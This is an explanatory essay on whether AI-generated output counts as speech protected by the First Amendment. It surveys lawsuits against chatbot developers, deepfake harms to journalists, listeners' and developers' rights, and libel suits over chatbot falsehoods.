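# Free speech arguments for and against regulating AI output

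## What AI output is and how free speech law applies to it

AI output is the text, images, audio or video that a generative model produces, usually in answer to a user's prompt. Governments have begun to regulate some of it, and people who believe it harmed them have begun to sue the companies that build the models. Opponents call these rules and lawsuits censorship. Supporters reply that some AI output frightens other people into silence, so rules against it also protect speech.

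Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her son's suicide. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) recounts her allegation that the chatbots led users like him to "conflate reality and fiction". The company argued that the chatbots' words are speech and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech", bars the suit. The Free Speech Center reported that the judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but let the company invoke its users' right to receive it.

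The other example is a deepfake, which is realistic synthetic or altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. In April 2018 Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in Mumbai who had criticised India's ruling party, received a pornographic video with her face on another woman's body. Ayyub told The World (2019) that members of the party spread the video, and that one leader's post of it was shared about 200,000 times. She stayed off Twitter and Facebook for two to three months because she feared that anything she did there would prompt someone to share the video again. A year later she still did not know who had made it.

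### The four parties

Four parties may have a stake in a piece of AI output: the developer who built the system, the user who prompted it, the target whom the output depicts or attacks, and the audience that sees it. One person can fill more than one of these roles. Garcia's son was both user and audience, and there was no target. Ayyub was only a target. The user was a stranger, and by her account the audience included her father, her brother and much of India. People who argue about AI and free speech often consider only one of these arrangements.

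Developers claim that building a chatbot involves expressive choices. At a panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, gave examples including whether the model has a sense of humour and how strongly it pushes back when a user seems wrong. The nearest precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a majority of the Supreme Court described the way a social network selects and orders the posts in its feeds as expressive. Brown (2026) accepts the parallel in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* but identifies a weakness. Under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), conduct counts as expression only if someone intends it to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and a user blocked by a guardrail against sexual talk may not recognise any message in it.

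People use AI models to get information and to make things. US law recognises an interest in getting information as a right of listeners and readers to receive speech, whatever its source. Barthold gives the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights, though Americans have a First Amendment right to read him. As an example of making things, Brown imagines someone who generates a deepfake of Donald Trump kowtowing to Xi Jinping and posts it on TikTok. Viewers can understand its political point without believing the image is real. It is less clear whether the user is the image's author, since the model determines most of the fine detail.

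The target's most obvious complaint concerns privacy or reputation, but speech is also at stake because many attackers want the target to stop talking. Francesca Donner, who edits the news site The Persistent, says in UN Women's *The goal is silence* (2026) that those who attack visible women want them "to stop writing, talking, running for office". Targets may censor themselves by saying less or avoiding subjects, or they may withdraw from a platform, a job, a candidacy or public life. Ayyub did both. She left social media for a while, and said afterwards that the video had made her "a lot more careful". Not every deepfake of a journalist is meant to silence them. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) counted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries whom deepfakes targeted between December 2023 and December 2025, but RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (2026) notes that the most common kind uses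 a trusted person's face to run a scam.

The audience shares the right to receive information, but it also has an interest in not being deceived. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, an AI-generated audio clip went viral in which the journalist Monika Todova and a politician seemed to be planning to rig the vote. In that case, the audience's interest in hearing the clip conflicted with its interest in not being deceived.

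Hardly anyone argues that the model itself has speech rights. "Robots don't have First Amendment rights," said Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, on the same panel as Barthold. A few legal scholars have entertained the idea. Brown answers that a right protects somebody's interests, and a machine without interests has nothing for the right to protect.

### What an American court asks

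The First Amendment restrains the government, not private parties, so a claim under it first requires state action. X may delete a deepfake, and Character Technologies may stop its chatbots from discussing suicide, without raising a constitutional question. Online trolls cannot violate the First Amendment either, however many people they silence.

A private lawsuit can involve state action. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a court uses the power of the state when it orders damages for speech. An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement, and the state had argued that this was merely one private party suing another. Tone, who writes for the free speech group FIRE, builds on this case to argue that liability suits may restrict chatbots more than legislation does. He cites a tracker that lists nearly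 100 such suits against AI developers.

Then the court must decide whether the output is speech. Garcia's lawyers said that output is speech only if it reflects a human's intent to communicate, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Character Technologies relied on the long line of cases protecting books, songs and games, and argued that the medium makes no difference. In the passage that Courthouse News quotes, the judge found that the company had not explained how the chatbot resembled those media.

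It matters whose speech AI output is, because someone has to hold the right to free speech. If neither the developer nor the user is the speaker, the free speech argument depends on the right to receive information, and it is uncertain how much protection that right gives. Its defenders often cite *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist to whom the government had refused a visa. The Court accepted that the refusal affected the professors' First Amendment interests but ruled against them because the government had offered a legitimate reason for it. Judges defer heavily to the government on immigration, so the defeat may not apply to chatbots. Still, *Mandel* is better authority for the existence of the right than for its strength.

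Next the court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of what the speech says or shows. A statute forbidding chatbots to discuss abortion is clearly content-based. A ban on sexualised fakes is also content-based on its face, because whether an image breaks it depends on what the image shows. A limit on how many messages an automated account may send in an hour, whatever they contain, would be content-neutral.

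How strictly a court reviews a speech law usually depends on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires them to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few survive. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors failed this test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress was concerned about the collection of Americans' data rather than the content of the videos.

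A state can avoid strict scrutiny if the speech it regulates falls into an unprotected category, which US law may punish for its content. The main categories are true threats, defamation, obscenity, incitement, child sexual abuse material, and speech that is an integral part of a crime, such as coaching somebody through a bank robbery. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* describes Character Technologies' argument that its chatbots' words fit no such category and that all of Garcia's legal theories therefore fail.

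Deepfakes fit poorly into the categories of unprotected speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so falsehood alone does not remove protection. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, so it may not cover a fake nude that everybody knows is fake, and obscenity requires more than nudity. The Court has also been unwilling to add categories. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it refused to create one merely because a kind of speech did more harm than good. Non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent) therefore has no settled place among these categories. A law against it can still survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2020, Minnesota's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the state's ban on sharing real private sexual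 images.

### Attacking a whole law

A person prosecuted by a state can argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to them. A facial challenge is a suit against the whole law, often brought before anyone has enforced it. In most areas of law, such a suit succeeds only if the challenged law has practically no valid use. Free speech cases have a test that is easier to meet, called overbreadth, which invalidates a law if too many of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its lawful ones. Judges made this exception because people may give up lawful speech rather than risk a trial.

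*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is the precedent closest to AI images. Congress had banned pictures that appear to show a minor in a sexual situation, even if no real child took part. The Court struck the provision down as overbroad, reasoning that making such pictures abuses no child and that the ban would also cover serious films in which adults play teenagers. The Court did not rule on a separate clause about altered pictures of real, identifiable children, but it remarked that those pictures are closer to unprotected speech because they involve real children.

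Facial challenges have become harder to win since *Moody*. Brown writes that the Court ruled against Florida and Texas. That is fair to the Court's reasoning, but the judgment sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything each law covered. Challengers must now do that analysis. On the blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) attempts some of this analysis for Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which use AI to turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a realistic nude or sexualised one. He objects that the law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, and that the law does not require the image to be non-consensual.

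### Punishing a speaker and regulating a tool

Minnesota's law also raises the question of whom the law should regulate. A legislature can punish the user who makes or posts an image, or forbid the developer to offer the function at all. Barthold argues that a model, like a video camera, is a tool of speech, and that government cannot avoid the First Amendment by regulating tools. His example was a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper. The Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax of this kind in 1983.

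Product law offers a limited counter-analogy. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia after they relied on it and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the physical book was a product but the ideas in it were not. Tone explains that readers could sue if the binding exploded. A nudification tool is harder to classify. It delivers an image, which resembles the contents of the book, but the state can argue that the harm comes from what the tool does to a particular person, not from any idea a viewer might take from the picture. The law is clearer when the output is really an action, such as an AI agent breaking into somebody's server, because ordinary law on damage applies.

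The practical argument for regulating the tool is that the user often can't be traced. For *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards*, Ornelas (2026) interviewed a journalist in Rio de Janeiro. In early 2026, more than 20 accounts on X attacked her with fake nudes. X took the pictures down, but many of the accounts were bots or throwaways, and she could not trace anyone behind them. The drawback of regulating the tool is that the rule applies before anyone has misused it, so it can block lawful images along with abusive ones.

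Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act (1996) also complicates suits against developers. It shields online services from liability for what others post, but not for content they helped create. Lawyers dispute whether a model's answer is the developer's own creation or a reworking of what users and other people supplied. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* points to this difficulty with Grok, a chatbot tied to Elon Musk's network X that published its sexualised images directly on X.

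### Two meanings of "chilling effect"

Supreme Court justices began to write of a "chill" on speech in the 1950s and of a "chilling effect" in the 1960s. They were worried that the state would make people withhold lawful speech for fear of prosecution or ruinous damages. In *Sullivan* the Court said that such fear "dampens the vigor and limits the variety of public debate". Character Technologies' lawyers used the phrase in this sense when they warned of a chilling effect on the AI industry.

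The same phrase now also describes fear of private people. UNESCO called its 2021 study of online violence against women journalists *The Chilling*. UN Women's *Tipping point* (2026), which modelled its survey on UNESCO's, found that 45% of women journalists and media workers censor themselves on social media to avoid abuse. UN Women applies the phrase to Karen Davila, a Philippine broadcaster who received tens of thousands of vulgar and threatening comments an hour after she moderated a presidential debate in 2016, before generative AI was in wide use.

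American courts treat fear of the state differently from fear of trolls. Under the overbreadth rule, a court can strike down a law because fear of the state deters people from speaking. Fear of trolls is not a ground for striking down a law, because trolls are not the state. The government may cite that fear as an interest when it defends a law, but it must then prove that the harm is real and that the law would reduce it. European courts balance rights instead of sorting speech into categories. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", and judges ask whether a restriction on that freedom is proportionate to the right or interest it protects, including those of the person the speech targets.

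## The case that AI output is protected speech

People who defend AI output as protected speech have to say whose rights a restriction would violate, since the model has none. Some cite the rights of the audience, some those of the developer and some those of the user. A court could accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

In a 2016 article called *Siri-Ously?*, the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued that nothing in existing law "rules out" First Amendment rights for sufficiently complex AIs, as Salib (2024) reports. According to *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026), their main reasons were the value of speech to human listeners and the need to limit government suppression. They wrote before the public could hold a real conversation with a language model. It is now harder to say who is speaking, which weakens their argument, but readers can get far more out of a chatbot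 than anyone got out of Siri in 2016, which strengthens it.

### The audience's right to receive information

A federal law let the postal service hold Corliss Lamont's copy of the Chinese magazine *Peking Review* as communist propaganda unless he returned a card confirming that he wanted it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the card requirement, relying on Lamont's rights because the sender was a foreign government.

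*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that the rights of readers are the strongest basis for protecting what a chatbot writes. If free speech exists to help citizens govern themselves and find out what is true, it has to protect people who read as well as people who write. The US Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of their audiences, and readers can gain at least as much from an AI program. The paper gives the example of a state law restricting AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion. Such a law would deprive readers of arguments that might have changed their minds, whether a person or a program wrote them.

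*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, adds more cases. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the Court protected a Jehovah's Witness's right to distribute leaflets door to door and householders' right to receive them. Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that people have a right only to the information left after the state has regulated its source. A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that such a seller would stock fewer books, so his burden "would become the public's burden". Barthold argues that the same would happen if the state held developers responsible for everything their models might write.

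Barthold acknowledges that some of these precedents are weaker than the list suggests. He leaves out *Mandel*, the case of the Belgian Marxist, calling it "a wash". He concedes that *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which let a man keep obscene films at home, rests partly on the privacy of the home. Two years after *Stanley*, in *United States v. Reidel*, the Court held that Congress could still punish people for mailing obscene material to willing adults. So a right to receive something does not always include a right to supply it, at least when the material itself is unprotected.

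The harder objection is that the speaker in every one of these cases was human. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares the chatbot to a tree falling in a forest, which does not become a speaker because somebody hears the crash. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) offers material for a reply in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026). He cites *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in which a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech because it often conveys information that a human can understand and assess. Unlike a falling tree, a chatbot can give a tenant information about her legal rights, which she can check, doubt or act on. This is a good reply to the tree comparison, but it is an argument from principle, since none of the Supreme Court cases on the list involved words that no human had composed.

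The legal scholar Larry Lessig raises a different objection, that having an audience does not always make political speech protected. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain foreigners, even though the listeners would have been American voters. Volokh and colleagues reply that *Bluman* rests on special rules about foreigners in elections and does not affect *Lamont*. They are probably right, but *Bluman* does show that listeners' rights can lose to a strong enough competing interest.

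The defenders' examples are nearly all text that conveys ideas or information. Barthold leaves deepfake laws to others because, he says, they concern what a user does with the output. An audience has a clear interest in a chatbot's account of abortion law, but its interest in a fake nude of a real woman is much harder to describe, since the image tells viewers nothing true about her.

### Developers as editors

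The majority in *Moody* wrote that choosing what goes into a compilation, and organising it, "is expressive activity of its own". Barthold applies this to each stage of building a model, where a developer decides which texts to train on, which objectives to set, which answers to reward and which requests the model should refuse. His best evidence is the reaction to Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google paused the feature and changed it. Barthold argues that nobody should have cared about the pictures if they didn't result from anyone's choices.

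Volokh and his co-authors liken an AI company to a publisher who sets up a newspaper to get the most reliable reporting. They trust this argument least, admitting that it "may prove too much", since a company's hiring and budgeting also shape what it says, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of that. But they think Dan Burk goes too far the other way when he compares AI output to patterns in clouds, which people find meaningful though nobody meant anything by them, because people build these models to produce content that humans understand. They leave the question open because users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

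*Moody* gives the argument limited support. Barthold notes in a footnote that the Court did not strictly need this part of the opinion for its ruling, though a majority joined it to guide the lower courts. The facts also differ, because the platforms in *Moody* applied their own policies to existing posts, whereas nobody at an AI company picks a given answer. The judge in Garcia's case relied on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* when she expressed doubt on this point. Barthold replies with *Hurley* (1995), in which the organisers of a Boston parade kept their free speech protection although they let almost anyone march and did not edit the marchers' messages. He also points out that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land.

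The editorial argument protects a developer's guardrails better than it protects each individual answer. If a state ordered developers to train a model to be "balanced", or forbade them to let it refuse certain topics, it would be overriding choices that people at the company made, much as Florida and Texas tried to do to social networks. A damages award over a sentence that no employee foresaw is less like the state laws in *Moody*.

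A developer that claims its model's answers as its own expression will also find it harder to deny that it published a libel, or to argue under Section 230 that the words came from someone else. FIRE (2025) observed in a brief in Garcia's case that the defendants had raised only the rights of users.

### Users speaking through a tool

Several federal appeals courts have held that people may film the police in public. Judges protect the filming because the footage can later inform others, even if the person holding the camera has not said anything yet. Volokh and colleagues make the same argument for AI programs, which people use to draft, edit and research what they will later publish. FIRE also cites appeals court decisions that refuse to separate the making of speech from the finished product. In one of them, the judges warned that the government could otherwise get around the Constitution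 by "damming the source of speech".

This argument is strongest when the user has something to say. A candidate who can't afford staff and uses a chatbot to write a leaflet is speaking, and so is someone who uses one to make a satirical picture of a president. Even *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* accepts that human speech amplified through a language model remains protected. The argument is weaker for a user who asks about a drug's side effects, because she wants an answer and has no message of her own. Volokh and colleagues compare her choice of prompt to a photographer's choice of what to record. But a photographer also decides where to stand and when to press the button, while a one-line prompt leaves nearly all of the wording to the model.

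The comparison with a camera both hurts and helps a person targeted by AI output. If the user is the speaker, the user is also liable for unlawful output, just as a photographer is liable for an unlawful picture.

### Which argument can stand alone

If a court decides that the developer did not choose the words and that the user merely asked a question, the user is still a listener with a right to receive information. Barthold invites readers who dislike technology companies to forget the developer's claim and keep this one. If the court instead limits listeners' rights to human speech, users could still defend the leaflets they draft with chatbots, and developers could still defend their guardrails. But ordinary questions and answers, which make up much of what people do with chatbots, would have little protection. The case for protecting AI output therefore depends mostly on listeners'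 rights, whose strength the Supreme Court has left least certain.

Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, reports that scholars who favour protecting AI output argue that the protection rests at least on users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech.

Lyons argues that AI output can be protected without identifying a speaker. He calls the search for one a "misguided side quest", because courts protect anonymous and corporate speech and have never required a human author. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the violent video games case, the Court protected what a game's characters did in response to a player. But a human had written those characters, so the case does not quite settle whether speech needs a human author. A court will also hear a challenge only if someone has been injured. For Lyons, that person is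 the user who is "denied information she sought", so his argument still depends on the listener.

### Officials who want different answers

The defenders' greatest fear is that officials will decide what chatbots say about politics. Barthold recalls the library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where the regime keeps replacing the history books, and says that a government could rewrite a model faster and less noticeably. FIRE imagines a student who asks a chatbot about racial integration in the armed forces after the government has told developers to leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War. FIRE chose this example because federal agencies had removed similar material from their own websites early in 2025.

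Officials have since tried to influence chatbots' answers directly. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." The Jerusalem Post reports that he accused the companies of spreading "fake news" because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last. Reason quotes his phrase "AI-generated propaganda masquerading as fact" and reports that he demanded information on whether the companies had trained the chatbots to distort history. According to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, he threatened a claim for deceptive business practices. Platformer contrasts this with Representative Jim Jordan's earlier subpoenas to 16 technology companies, which sought to find out whether the Biden administration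 had pressed them to censor their AI products.

A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so a court that treats it as speech should easily reject a consumer-protection claim against it. If the court does not treat the ranking as speech, it would have no First Amendment reason to stop the case. Missouri's letters are therefore good evidence for those who argue that AI output is protected speech, even though the letters are threats and not court judgments.

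The other example is an executive order that President Trump signed the same month, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies use to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma they must not favour. Barthold thinks this order might be constitutional, since the government has wide control over speech it adopts as its own. But he argues that a president could apply the same order to every chatbot in the country if AI output had no protection. A developer that sells one model to everybody might find it cheaper to change it for everybody, though the order does not require that.

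These episodes support a rule against viewpoint control. They are weaker support for applying strict scrutiny to every restriction on AI output, because the Court already limits viewpoint discrimination even in unprotected speech. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), it struck down an ordinance against bigoted fighting words, an unprotected category, because the city had in effect favored one side's fighting words over the other's. Still, that doctrine applies only if a judge regards AI output as speech of some kind, which is the minimum the defenders ask for.

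### Damages suits and old panics

Most of the pressure on developers comes from private plaintiffs, but the defenders say this makes no difference to the argument for protection. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court said that fear of damages may be "markedly more inhibiting" than fear of a criminal prosecution. The Alabama jury had awarded $500,000, a thousand times the maximum fine under the state's criminal libel law, and the newspaper had none of the safeguards of a criminal trial.

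FIRE cites cases in which plaintiffs tried to hold media companies liable for the effects of their work. In *Zamora* (1979) a judge ruled for the television networks after a family said their son had become addicted to television violence and imitated it. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997) a judge wrote that a duty to police recordings would leave only "the most bland, least controversial music" on sale. Lyons puts Garcia's suit in the same category, whatever its legal label, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. He compares it with *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred an emotional distress claim against people who picketed military funerals with anti-gay signs.

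In each case, a company that can't predict which words will bring a lawsuit will cut more than the law requires. The facts are less alike, because a chatbot, unlike a television network that sends the same programme to millions of strangers, writes its reply for one person, who may have just told it that he wants to die.

The historical argument comes from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants*, where Justice Scalia's majority opinion recounts earlier alarms over dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books, and holds that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, calls *Brown* a "formidable bulwark" for new communications technologies. California had also argued that video games were different because players take part. Scalia answered by quoting Judge Richard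 Posner, who wrote that all literature is interactive, and that better literature is more so. Barthold argues that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, it deserves the same treatment as earlier media, and if it proves extraordinarily persuasive, Americans have faced powerful ideas before, including Marxism, and kept the First Amendment.

*Brown* requires the state to prove harm, so a state that regulates chatbots should expect courts to demand the kind of evidence that California could not provide about video games. Past panics over new media do not show that the present fear is mistaken. The games also did not injure anyone they depicted, because their characters were invented, whereas strangers put the face of a real person, Rana Ayyub, into a pornographic video.

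### What protection would still allow

Defenders of protection for AI output accept that the law's existing exceptions to free speech still apply. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects broad protection for AI output, with exceptions that include defamation. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, says the other unprotected categories of speech would also remain unprotected, and thinks that many rules on data collection, privacy and disclosure would face only intermediate scrutiny. Fraud can also be punished, so a developer could not use free speech to defend a system that deceives people into giving up their savings. Barthold would let a state forbid a chatbot to pose as a licensed doctor or to tell a user that she need not consult one.

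FIRE uses defamation law to argue that AI output is speech. Defamation requires a false *statement*, so if a chatbot's words are not speech, they cannot defame anyone. An injured person could sue over a defective product instead. Still, treating output as speech need not leave the targets of false statements worse off, provided that libel law can be applied to a speaker with no mind.

### Whose mind counts when a model defames

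*Sullivan* requires a public official who sues for libel to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later cases extended the rule to other public figures. Private people can usually win by proving negligence. Justice Clarence Thomas wants the Court to abandon the rule, and repeated his objections in mid-2026 when, as Techdirt reports, the Court declined to hear Alan Dershowitz's appeal against CNN. For now the rule stands, and it depends on the defendant's state of mind. A language model does not know that a sentence is false in the sense the rule requires, and no employee reads the sentence before the user does.

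OpenAI won the first important American judgment on defamation by AI. In 2023 a journalist repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ABA Journal reports that it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as embezzling from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against him without a trial. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that she found a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts", given the warnings he had seen. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that she also found Walters had not shown negligence, so he could not show actual malice, and that he had not established damages.

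Eric Goldman, a law professor, writes on his blog that the judge seemed to treat a developer's efforts to reduce hallucinations (facts that a model invents and states confidently) as enough to rule out actual malice. He adds that she refused to hold a developer liable for every hallucination just because its model produced it. He is uneasy about her use of industry standards to judge negligence, because each side will need expensive experts to establish what the standards are. The ruling gives developers something like the protection that *Smith* gave booksellers, who were not held responsible for a book they knew nothing about.

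The legal position changes once someone tells the company that its AI is making false statements. Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programmes, complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He then sued over 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October, including claims that he had been accused of raping a minor and had taken part in the attack on the Capitol. Google does not contend that any of them is true. In July 2026 the Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

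The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog by law professors, had already explained that the malice must be the company's and not the AI's. Adams applied an existing rule for institutions, under which the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At a newspaper those people are reporters or editors, but it isn't obvious who they are at Google, and the company objected that letters to its lawyers didn't prove its engineers' state of mind. Adams was not convinced that the legal department fell outside the responsible group, since running such tools is "certainly a team effort". She distinguished *Walters* because that case was decided on the evidence, and the plaintiff had not shown that anyone at OpenAI knew the output would probably be false.

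Adams's ruling does not settle whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can be. At this stage, a Delaware plaintiff also needs only a possible claim. Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's own "admissions", including that Google engineered it to harm its executives' political opponents and that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Adams called the first theory "sensational" but let it proceed to discovery. The admissions are poor evidence, because a model that generates false rape accusations can also generate a false confession, and the letters are a stronger part of his case.

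Readers also treat different products differently. James Keene, whose memoir became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, told people he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Judge Thomas Durkin let most of Keene's claim go forward in September 2026, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Durkin held that somebody who searches Google for a man's net worth is looking for facts, unlike a journalist who has repeatedly seen a chatbot's disclaimers. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false claims, and Google argued that users could have checked it. Durkin answered that a citation gives readers a reason to think they don't need to do more research.

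Developers had hoped Section 230 would protect them, but Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that it does not cover content the AI generates. Courts will therefore probably have to apply libel law's existing fault rules, which work reasonably well after a complaint but badly before one. Before a complaint, a public figure will almost never find anyone at the company who knew the statement was false. After a complaint, someone does know, but it is unclear what that person must then do. A newspaper can retract an article, but a developer that blocks one sentence may see the same accusation return a week later in other words, attributed to a different invented source.

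The defenders have reason to watch how companies respond to lawsuits. Starbuck, a political activist, had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the Capitol attack. They settled in August 2025, which gave him a remedy for the false accusation. He went on to advise Meta on bias in its AI, and so gained a say in how its chatbot handles politics.

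## The case that AI output is not the developer's protected speech

Starbuck and Keene sued Google over false sentences that nobody at Google wrote. Critics of developers' free speech claims argue that a company cannot call words its own protected speech if nobody at the company chose them. Some go further and say the words are nobody's speech, which leaves open what rights readers have.

### Nobody chose the words

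Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when ChatGPT answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer isn't communicating because it built a system that can say almost anything, including things its staff know nothing about and opinions they would reject. A video game can tell its designer's personal story, but in that case the designer chose the story. The user isn't communicating either, because she is asking for something she didn't already have in mind, and if a friend answered her question, nobody would call the friend's words hers. Salib compares developers to parents, who do not speak through everything their children say.

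Salib also rules out the model and the company as the speaker. He argues that the Constitution protects only human speakers within US jurisdiction, so the model has no rights. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the company can't acquire a right to words that none of them spoke. He adds that engineers do not write the numerical weights that determine a model's answers. Training sets the weights, and nobody can read them well enough to predict the reply to a new prompt.

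Salib, who also advises the Center for AI Safety, was worried that free speech protection would threaten laws against dangerous AI output, such as help with making chemical weapons. If the output is protected speech, those laws face strict scrutiny, and he thinks the versions most likely to prevent a catastrophe would struggle to survive it.

Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, propose a simpler test. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights*, they would count words as speech only if the speaker knew, while speaking, what he was saying. On their account, no output from a model trained by gradient descent passes. This is the standard training method, which adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. The test is easy to apply, but it would also exclude search results and social media feeds. That is hard to reconcile with *Moody*,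 because platforms enforce many of their rules with trained filters that remove posts no employee has seen.

Lawyers for the families suing chatbot companies make the argument more bluntly. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Matthew Bergman calls the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" and says a chatbot is "on its own" once someone has set its rough parameters. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project helped bring Garcia's case, distinguishes words from speech and says only speech deserves protection.

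A reply to Salib on Lawfare again compares AI companies to newspaper publishers, since the companies guide their programs through training data and fine-tuning. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, thinks current chatbots are still linked to human beings. He would have courts examine the evidence in each case, including how much of the training data was written by people and whether the user's prompts shaped the result.

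These replies show that people influence a model's output, which Salib can accept, since parents influence their children too. Mwafulirwa's evidence also does little for the developer, because the training data was written mostly by people outside the company and the prompts come from users. The intent argument is therefore strong against a developer that claims a particular answer as its own expression, but much weaker against one that defends a rule its staff wrote, such as an instruction to refuse to write racial abuse, because somebody chose that rule.

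### Handing the editing to a machine

An editor can have First Amendment rights in a newspaper without having written any of it. Developers can therefore compare themselves to editors even though they did not write the AI's words. Peters (2024) challenges this comparison in *Machine Manipulation*, which considers social media companies that use AI to moderate and recommend posts. He argues that this use of AI harms the values for which the First Amendment protects editors, namely democratic self-government, the marketplace of ideas and personal autonomy. His reasons are that AI can manipulate what people want and do, and that people hand their decisions over to it. He concludes that AI editing should get less protection than human editing.

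Manipulation is a poor basis for this distinction. Volokh told Bloomberg Law that "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative," citing *Romeo and Juliet*, which makes teenage suicide romantic. Many human editors have also frightened readers to sell newspapers. The point about handing over decisions is better because a judge can ask whether a person made a decision and doesn't have to rule on which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

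Peters is arguing about what the law should value, and current doctrine may not support his view. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, wants AI-made pornography and political misinformation regulated, but thinks prevailing doctrine protects both. She argues that the Supreme Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of editors.

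At the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's panel in September 2026, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that some of the things developers do to create chatbots are expressive, "but a lot of them are not", and that it is difficult to work out which are which. She saw the greatest danger in officials who want to control the information and viewpoints that people get. Kate Ruane said that the speech interests belong particularly to users, though she thinks developers have some too. Even Barthold, who spoke for the technology companies' trade association, said he had deliberately put the companies' own rights third, after the right to receive information and the right to use tools of speech.

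Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion from the case law. They expect courts to protect what people use language models to create, without treating the models themselves as speakers.

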